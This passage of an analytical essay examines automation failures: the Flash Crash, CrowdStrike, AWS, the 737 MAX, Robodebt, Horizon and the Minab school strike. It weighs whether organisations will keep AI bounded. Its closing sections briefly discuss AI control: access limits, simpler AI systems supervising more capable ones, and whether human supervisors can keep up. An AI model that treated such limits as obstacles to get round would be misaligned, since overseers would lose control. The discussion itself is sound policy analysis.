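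US exchanges already had a rule for stopping the whole market, but it required a fall of at least 10%. They had no common rule for pausing a single stock. Within weeks, the SEC's chairman told Congress that the exchanges would introduce one. From June 2010 they paused a stock for five minutes if it moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with a moving price band for each stock. Nobody can trade the stock outside the band, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge.

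The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 is the best evidence that halts work, because prices began to recover as soon as it ended. But this is only one case, and prices had fallen far enough that buyers might have returned anyway. In March 2020, falling prices triggered four market-wide halts, and trading resumed each time without the absurd prices of 2010.

The newer trading-halt rules worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they caused nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders couldn't value a fund while some of the shares it held were halted, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. Halts can therefore interact badly, like the programs they are meant to restrain. They also didn't protect Knight from its losses, because a halt depends on how far a stock's price has moved, not on how much one firm has bought.

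### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where it can watch what other programs do. An error there crashes the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a faulty update, and more than 8 million Windows machines began crashing and restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

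The update contained new rules for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that rules of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, but the software on the computer supplied only 20. This did no harm for months, because the tests and the early rules accepted any value for item 21, so the software never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value for item 21. When the software tried to read the missing item, it read the wrong part of memory and crashed Windows.

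CrowdStrike checked rules with a program before release, but the program was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 items. The checker and the rules relied on the same wrong definition, so this was a common-cause failure.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the update disabled an average of over 100,000 machines a minute. Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Most of the harm therefore fell on CrowdStrike's customers and the people they served.

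CrowdStrike sent out the attack rules without a staged release, in which an update goes to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. It did stage updates to its main software, testing them on its own computers and then on volunteers'. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The attack rules bypassed these constraints because CrowdStrike wanted to respond to new attacks quickly and treated the rules as data, not code. If it had sent them to 1% of machines first, the crashes would probably have stopped at about 80,000 machines, since the fault appeared almost immediately.

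CrowdStrike has since made the software check the length of the list before reading from it, which prevents this particular crash. It also now releases attack rules in stages and lets customers control when they receive them. The public evidence for how well the staged releases work comes from CrowdStrike's own description of them.

Trying new code on a few machines first catches only the faults that show up during the trial. Knight installed its new code in stages, over several days from 27 July, but no order carried the reused flag until 1 August, so the stages did not reveal the fault.

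### The Amazon outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database service, which many other AWS services depended on, became unreachable in northern Virginia. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) records more than 15 hours of disruption that affected Slack and Snapchat, among others. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

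Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. The addresses change often as AWS adds machines or removes broken ones, so software updates them. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses, called a plan. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, each try to enter the latest plan in DNS. AWS runs three so that updates continue if one or two fail.

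AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of these copies came into conflict:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and Enactor B put the newest one in place.
3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the newest plan with its old one. It didn't repeat its check, which was now out of date.
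4. Enactor B began its routine clean-up and deleted plans much older than its own. One of them was the plan that Enactor A had just put into use, so DynamoDB's entry was left with no addresses at all.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the entry by hand. Each Enactor had followed its instructions, but the result depended on which one acted first, a fault programmers call a race condition. AWS had added the extra Enactors to make the system more reliable, but they also made it possible for one to overwrite another's work. A second check just before the change, or a ban on deleting a plan in use, would have prevented the outage.

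Engineers traced the problem to DNS after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Most of the disruption came afterwards. AWS's physical servers have to renew a registration every few minutes, and they couldn't do so while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, so many servers tried to register at once that their requests expired before the system reached them. Suppose a system handles 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. Once more than 5,000 are waiting, those at the back expire and have to be sent again, and the system can spend all its time on requests that are no longer valid. AWS had no procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted the machines that handled the queue.

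Another automatic safeguard then made things worse. AWS tests the machines that handle network traffic and removes any that seem broken. New machines were starting before their network connections were ready, so healthy ones failed the test and were removed, then returned when they passed the next one. Engineers ended the resulting connection errors at 9:36 a.m. by switching off part of this automation.

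AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity the tests can remove at once, and to limit incoming work more tightly as the queue grows. Like the trading limit that Knight lacked, these measures restrict how much a program can do before a person looks at it.

AWS has not published evidence of how well they work, and its past incidents are a reason for caution. AWS lists five incidents in northern Virginia from November 2020 to October 2025, which began in several services. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure in September 2015 in which servers also overwhelmed an internal system with repeated requests. AWS fixed that system, but a similar overload occurred in another one ten years later.

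### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and Apple had outages within a week in November 2026 (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The Federal Aviation Administration's outage grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack caused them.

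The US National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble with an internal classified network for three days from 17 November, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed this to urgent repairs to PHP, a common programming language in which researchers had found security flaws. Some systems didn't restart properly after staff patched them.

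Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI had helped find flaws in PHP. But Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reports that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw that prompted the NSA's patching. The agency staggered its employees' arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the network. A source told Matishak that the agency's classified national security work continued.

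This example is weaker than the others because officials haven't published a technical account, so outsiders don't know whether the NSA tried the patches on a few machines first, or what it has changed since. But it shows why an organisation might skip a staged release. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of exploiting a flaw, which would cost $100 million, and the patch has a 5% chance of causing a $50 million outage. Waiting a day to test the patch costs $1 million on average and saves up to $2.5 million. If attackers become five times as likely to strike, waiting a day costs $5 million on average, and it makes sense to patch at once and accept some outages.

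Microsoft traced its 11 November outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, so months of use hadn't exposed the fault.

### How quickly markets and services recovered

One reply to all these cases is that the damage was brief. Share prices recovered the same afternoon in 2010, and AWS was mostly working again by the next day. But stopping a fault quickly didn't guarantee a quick recovery:

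| Failure | Time until the fault stopped | Time from start to near-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | 13 minutes of rapid decline | About 36 minutes |
| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes | Knight never recovered the money |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | 10 days, for about 99% of machines |
| AWS | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 14½ hours |
| NSA | Not public | About three days |

The market recovered fastest because the companies behind the shares hadn't changed. Anyone who saw a sound company's shares trading for a cent had a good reason to buy, and the pause gave people and programs a moment to detect such prices. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades, because they had the authority to do so and a record of every trade.

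AWS recovered because its engineers could turn off the automation and do its work themselves. But some of their repair tools depended on the database that had failed, so they had to get those tools working first. Companies that plan to fall back on manual control need tools that don't rely on the broken system.

CrowdStrike withdrew its update faster than AWS repaired its address book, but computers that crashed each time they started often couldn't download a correction, so someone had to go to many of them and delete the faulty file. If each of 8 million repairs took 15 minutes, the total would be 2 million hours, or about a year's work for 1,000 people. Customers made the repairs in days because their own staff worked in thousands of places at once.

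Recovery also didn't compensate everyone who lost money. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled only trades more than 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor whose shares sold at half price had to accept the loss. In Knight's case, they cancelled trades in just six of the 154 stocks.

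## Harm from systems that work as built

Some systems cause harm while doing exactly what their specification requires, so there is no fault in the program to find. Knight Capital's router, by contrast, did something nobody at the firm wanted, and staff could see that it was broken once they looked in the right place.

Ordinary testing can't reveal this kind of problem, because testers take the expected answers from the specification, and if the specification is wrong, so are those answers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use an engineering distinction between verification, which means checking whether a team built the system right, and validation, which means checking whether it built the right system. They warn that validation can fail too, because someone has to anticipate the conditions in which people will use the system.

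One of their examples is a program that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the sickest patients, but had it predict each patient's healthcare costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated them as healthier than they were. The developers were concerned about bias and still missed this. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered the problem in 2019, found that the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. They calculated that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 18% to 47%.

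### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

The software was called MCAS. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to lift the nose when the aircraft is already flying nose-high. Boeing added MCAS so that the aircraft would handle as regulators required. It moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, and worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up:

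1. A vane on the side of the aircraft measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. There were two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds, which pushed the nose down.
3. The pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control wheel. Five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS checked the same vane again. If the reading was still too high, it moved the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees.

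The limit therefore applied to each activation, not to the total movement. The stabiliser could move a little under 5 degrees in that direction, so two uncorrected activations could take it to the end of its range. Boeing's original design was safer because it allowed a movement of only 0.6 degrees and also required a separate sensor to detect a sharp manoeuvre. Boeing raised the limit and dropped the sensor condition in 2016, after test flights showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speeds.

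The vane on the Lion Air aircraft was a repaired part that read about 21 degrees too high. This component had failed, but MCAS responded to its reading as Boeing had specified.

Boeing's engineers rated a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without also simulating a failed vane. On the real flights, the failed vane also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had to deal with several alarms at once. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond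 in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

The assumption about pilots made an enormous difference to the risk. Suppose a vane gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. To meet aviation's target of one catastrophe in a billion hours, pilots would have to recover in all but 1 of every 10,000 cases:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ an hour.

If pilots failed 1 time in 10, as HSE assumes for a plant operator responding to an alarm, the rate would be 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the target. Three crews are known to have faced this failure in service, and two of them crashed. The third flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, with an extra pilot in the cockpit to help.

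On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who lost control soon afterwards. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. They then had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel. They had left the engines near take-off power, which added to the aircraft's speed, and at that speed they couldn't move the wheel. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

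Kroll and colleagues attribute Boeing's decisions to business pressure. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar function had worked well on its KC-46 military tanker, but the tanker's version compared two sensors. The congressional investigation found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators required simulator training for the MAX. This gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change that pilots didn't need to know about.

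After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It reminded pilots how to cut the power and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate, and regulators then grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. The new MCAS has limits that Boeing could have built into the first version. It compares both vanes and switches itself off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

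### Robodebt

In Australia, the amount of unemployment benefit a person could claim depended on their earnings in each fortnight, while tax records generally showed their earnings for a whole year. From 2015, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services used a program to compare the two. If they didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the program spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit. The department then demanded repayment of anything it had paid above the new figure.

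Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were slightly more complicated.) A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other half, and claims the full benefit. Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | While employed | While unemployed |
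|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit on the averaged income | Not claimed | A$100 |
| False overpayment | None | A$450 |

Her benefit on an income of A$1,000 would be 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$100. The program therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850. She owes nothing, but to prove it she might need payslips from a job she left years ago.

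Averaging works only if a person earns about the same every fortnight, and people who need unemployment benefit for part of a year usually don't. A tester who gave the program an annual income of A$26,000 and expected A$1,000 a fortnight would find no error, because the arithmetic is correct. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, made a similar check in 2017 and concluded that the debts were accurate on the information the department had.

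The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid back roughly A$750 million. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. It also found that the scheme had cost the government over half a billion dollars more than it recovered, although ministers had expected it to save billions.

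The commission described a long series of warnings. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that averaging income in this way would not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out this advice. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debts, wrote to the head of Human Services explaining how the scheme was producing false debts. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he made several similar rulings that year. An appeal might have led to a public precedent, but Human Services didn't appeal, and it continued averaging.

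In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and officials never asked for a final version. The commission also found that the two departments set out to mislead the Ombudsman's investigation. The government stopped using averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

### Horizon

The British Post Office's software, by contrast, was faulty. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu that sometimes showed money was missing when it wasn't. The Post Office made the people who ran the branches repay the money, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office controlled most of that evidence. If the Post Office had accepted that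 Horizon could be wrong, it could have investigated the shortfalls and corrected the accounts.

More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on the Post Office's Horizon system. A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that its bugs could cause false shortfalls, and Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The bugs alone would have caused wrong balances and tedious checking, but most of the harm came from the Post Office treating Horizon's figures as proof of a crime.

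### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were already calling parents to collect their children.

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the most detailed count. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and estimated 157 to 168 deaths in total. Iranian state media reported 168. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts the number at 175 or more. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites state media for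 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in all, but the 168 may be the usual total for all the dead, misreported as children. Airwars' range is the best documented because it is based on victims identified by name.

The main official finding comes from a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission of independent experts, who reported in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that US forces had carried out the attack and that it was a war crime. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the experts found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. They considered the failure to update the targeting databases and confirm the target worse than negligence. In their view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

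Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the missile worked as built and hit the building that planners had set as its target. The mission's findings are not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected them.

The Pentagon had published no findings by mid-September. In March, two unnamed officials told The Intercept that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and cited an investigation. But the Associated Press reports that he said the same month that he hadn't read the Pentagon's report and didn't think the United States had carried out the strike.

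### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the base. According to The New Arab, satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance to the school. Planners used a record that still listed the school as a military building.

Most of what is known about the reasons comes from anonymous sources. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, but that this hadn't reached the people who develop targets. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, US senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that staff had kept revalidating the site as a legitimate target after the analyst raised concerns in 2019. Kaine relied on public reporting, and he asked the Pentagon what formal procedure analysts have for challenging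 a target.

Three sources told CNN that the military's software for developing targets had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency". The New Arab, which summarises that story, adds that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes to the site, but nobody had added the finding to the target database. Another US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. These accounts are consistent, but some may come from the same people, and officials from one agency have an interest in blaming another.

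Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the military's list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, was well known to be out of date. He said Hegseth's cuts to the office had stopped its work on updating the list. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

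The strike nominally had several protection layers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the US military handles a target it has chosen in advance. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and in the last 24 to 48 hours other people check that each target is still legitimate. But reviewers who see only the outdated record have little reason to object. Like the alarm and trip that shared a sensor, their reviews then add very little protection against an error in the record.

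### Whether AI was to blame

Suspicion quickly fell on the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. Albergotti describes it as a program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence so that staff can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. It also uses large language models such as Claude to summarise documents.

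Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed people instead. They said the base would have been on a list the military had built over decades, while the AI mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime. Just Security reports that investigators were considering human error, an AI-assisted system or both, though officials thought AI was an unlikely cause.

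The evidence suggests that AI didn't choose the school, because the error in the record was years old and the target was a fixed site. Automation could still have contributed in another way. If Maven allowed staff to prepare more strikes than they could check, that might help explain why they ignored the warnings about old data. Nobody has published enough about the planning to confirm this or rule it out.

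Albergotti also claims that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because it could have found the school by comparing satellite images or searching the internet, where an Iranian business directory listed it. This is plausible, but the military already had software that could compare images, and reviewers used it only for targets they found suspicious. An AI system working from the same outdated record could easily have repeated the error if nobody had asked it to check.

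Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval might not guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case supports their point even if AI played no part, because people approved the target and had years to correct the record. Automation bias could weaken such approval further. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 might not help, because software that only recommends targets can fall outside the senior review it requires.

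### Why the warnings didn't work

Someone inside the organisation saw the problem early in at least three of these cases. A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Government lawyers in Australia objected to averaging before Robodebt began, and the US analyst apparently recognised the school. The argument that organisations will limit automation because they foresee the harm therefore holds only if the person who foresees it can change what the organisation does.

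Constraining a system is difficult when the organisation that sets the limits also benefits from loosening them. Boeing designed MCAS and employed many of the engineers who certified the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The Department of Human Services calculated the debts and handled the first complaints about them, and the Post Office investigated and prosecuted people using its own accounts as evidence. The US military keeps the list of targets and the list of places it mustn't hit. Each organisation made the mistaken assumption and was also the main safeguard against harm from its system, so one bad judgment could defeat several safeguards at once.

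Kroll and colleagues find the same weakness in official critics, the people an organisation appoints to question its plans. Such a critic changes little without independence, access to information and influence over the decision. The researchers argue that a warning works only if managers have agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive, instead of reopening the argument each time. At Minab, this could have meant software that removed a target from the strike plan when the intelligence on it was too old, until someone checked it again. This rule would be much stronger than an alert that busy officials can dismiss, but it would also remove some real military targets that nobody had time to recheck.

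The evidence comes mainly from disasters, so it can't show how many organisations ignored similar warnings without consequences. But the way these cases ended supports the argument for outside checks. One court case ended Robodebt, and another exposed Horizon. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. No outside body has comparable power over US target lists.

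An organisation can also shift the blame to whoever was nearest to the harm. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, but not Uber. She had been looking away, so the charge had some basis, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge's research suggests people do badly.

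### The same mistakes at manual speed

One could object that automation did no harm of its own, because people wrote the specifications, kept the records and ignored the warnings. One way to test this objection is to ask what would have happened if people had made the same mistakes while working by hand.

The objection is weakest for the 737 MAX. On an earlier 737 without MCAS, the same false reading would have shaken the control column and produced confusing warnings, but nothing would have pushed the nose down. The pilots would still have been seriously distracted and could have made a fatal mistake, but they wouldn't have had to bring the nose back up every few seconds.

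Robodebt is a mixed case, because officials had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015. They investigated about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for payslips. By late 2016 the automated system was sending about 20,000 notices a week. At the old rate, the department would have handled about 88,000 cases between July 2015 and November 2019, and staff would have checked many of those people's actual earnings. So automation turned an occasional bad practice into false debts for hundreds of thousands of people. Automation was also the reason for the scheme, since the expected savings depended on not paying staff to look up payslips. But working more slowly would not have made averaging lawful or led senior officials to follow legal advice.

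Horizon's automation mainly made errors harder to challenge. Someone with paper accounts could check their own sums and find the mistake. Horizon's users couldn't inspect its code or see all of its records, and each of them was disputing figures from a system that thousands of other branches seemed to use without trouble.

The objection is strongest for Minab, because a similar mistake happened long before Maven existed and with far fewer targets to check. On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA was looking for a Yugoslav arms agency and picked the wrong building. The embassy had moved into that building in 1996, but the military's databases still gave its old address, so the reviews that should have caught the mistake didn't.

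Speed can still make such mistakes more frequent. Suppose 20 reviewers each have 20 working hours to check a list before a campaign begins. They can spend four hours on each target if there are 100, but only 24 minutes if there are 1,000. If 1 record in 500 is dangerously out of date and the reviewers catch none of them, the shorter list leads to an average of 0.2 wrongful strikes and the longer list to an average of 2. Albergotti acknowledges that automation could, in the grimmest case, make deadly errors at scale.

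Better software could reduce the number again. If a program compared old and new satellite images for every target and flagged nine out of ten outdated records, the longer list would lead to 0.2 wrongful strikes, the same as the shorter one. But someone would still have to remove the flagged sites from the list, and at Minab nobody removed the school after the analyst identified it.

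## Whether organisations will go on keeping automation bounded

The ignored warnings at Boeing, in the Australian government and before the Minab strike are evidence against the claim that organisations limit automation because losing control of it harms them. This evidence doesn't refute the claim, because when an organisation acts on a warning, there is usually no disaster to investigate.

The fullest case for the claim is *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its largest effects to take decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as a worldview rather than a proof, but their reasoning fits into five premises:

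1. An organisation that loses control of an automated system suffers for it.
2. The organisation can see the harm coming, and has to answer for harm to other people.
3. It has methods of limiting the system that work.
4. Competition doesn't reward organisations for dropping those limits.
5. Failures stay small enough for organisations and regulators to learn from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to become part of the business in some uses of AI, as it did in transport, but not in others, as happened with social media. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so their argument doesn't apply to Patriot crews, target lists or nuclear warning systems.

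### Waymo, Cruise and Uber

The evidence that losing control is bad for business comes largely from self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and believe that differences in safety helped cause the differences in their success. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture and expands cautiously, leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record and closed its robotaxi business. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics accuse of testing its software on customers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was too early to say how much its attitude to safety would harm the company.

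Cruise is their best example. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but the software hadn't detected that someone was under the car. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting what had happened. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country.

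But General Motors, which owned Cruise, kept paying for the robotaxis for another year. When it stopped in December 2024, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Waymo started four years before Cruise, as a Google project, and its parent company could afford many years of losses. A rich and patient owner might explain both Waymo's caution and its success. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, but Uber didn't sell its self-driving unit until December 2020, when the pandemic had hurt its main business and it was trying to become profitable.

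Safety could still have mattered in each case, since a company that is short of money is least able to recover from an accident. But comparing four companies after their fates were mostly known can't separate the effect of safety from the effects of money and timing. Waymo's low crash rates show that a cautious company can make a safe product, but not that caution made the company successful.

A regulator stopped Cruise before customers had much chance to go elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role in the industry as small but helpful, yet they also say losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. The case is better evidence that the threat of losing a licence restrains companies than that market forces alone do.

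### Harm that is hard to see or trace

Knight Capital bore most of its own loss and still failed to prevent it, so exposure to harm isn't enough to ensure prevention if managers don't foresee the harm. Other companies have a weaker incentive to prevent harm because nobody can prove that they caused it.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own argument. The algorithms that choose what each user sees have been blamed for many social problems, and they say the companies arguably neglected safety. TikTok's success put pressure on its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Harm from these algorithms is also harder to trace than harm from a car crash, where investigators have a time, a place and a vehicle to examine. If a teenager becomes depressed after two years of using several apps, it is very hard to say how much any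 one of them contributed, and researchers still disagree about the effects in general.

Suppose a change to a feed would cost a company £10 million a year in advertising and prevent £50 million of harm. A company that had to pay for all the harm would make the change. If victims could prove the cause in only one case in ten, the change would save the company £5 million in damages, so the company would lose money by making it.

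Epic's sepsis tool is an example of how harm can stay hidden even from the organisation using a system. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the tool on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. It missed most sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of the stays, but only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Doctors could see the false alarms, but missed cases were much less obvious because the screen showed no alert and some patients with sepsis die even with good treatment. A hospital had to compare alerts with outcomes for thousands of patients to find the problem.

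Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool when arguing that organisations adopt complex models slowly in high-stakes work because the models are hard to validate. But hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when Wong's team published. Epic changed the tool the following year, so outside testing led to a correction, but only after years of use.

For cases like these, they propose that governments gather evidence early and require companies to be open about new uses of AI. They note that in the first decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, and that transport has had over a century to develop its standards. The proposal is reasonable, but under it organisations will answer for hidden harm only if governments act before the harm is well understood.

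### From narrow systems to general agents

Organisations can limit AI in many ways that fall between approving every action and trusting the system completely. Besides the trips, access limits and audits that other industries use, Narayanan and Kapoor list systems that pass uncertain decisions to a person and simpler, more reliable AI systems that supervise more capable ones. They also mention formal verification, which is proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

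The successes described earlier came mostly from narrow systems, whose engineers knew what to guard against. An automatic trip protects a petrol tank because the engineers know that the danger is overfilling. A company can't write a similar rule for every task that a general-purpose agent might take on. It can still restrict the agent's access, for example by blocking it from the payment system so that it can't make payments. But people buy general agents to work across many programs and records, so tight restrictions remove much of the benefit.

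Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect control to last even if AI improves itself, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in access rights, laws and the organisations that deploy it. A better algorithm doesn't remove those limits. They also argue that risks arise when organisations deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives people many chances to intervene.

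*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, rejects the comparison between AI and electricity. It argues that earlier technologies helped people act on the world, while AI can act for itself, and that slow adoption is a fact about institutions rather than the technology. It also argues that anyone who always infers from past false alarms that the next change will be ordinary can never expect a change larger than earlier ones. These points weaken any argument from electricity to AI. But institutions set the limits on automation, so their behaviour is relevant evidence here even if AI is unprecedented.

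The two sides also disagree about whether human supervisors can keep up with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI far outperforms people mainly where speed matters, as in chess, and that in most other work people using AI tools won't fall far behind AI alone. But according to the critique, AI has overtaken people at predicting protein structures, where speed was not the obstacle, and has proved theorems that people had worked on for years.

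A supervisor doesn't always need to be as capable as the system it supervises. A simple program can check every step of a proof that no person could have found, and a switch that cuts the power can stop any machine that runs on that power. Supervision becomes much harder when checking the work takes as much skill as doing it, as with a long business plan, or when nobody can tell that something is wrong until the damage is done.

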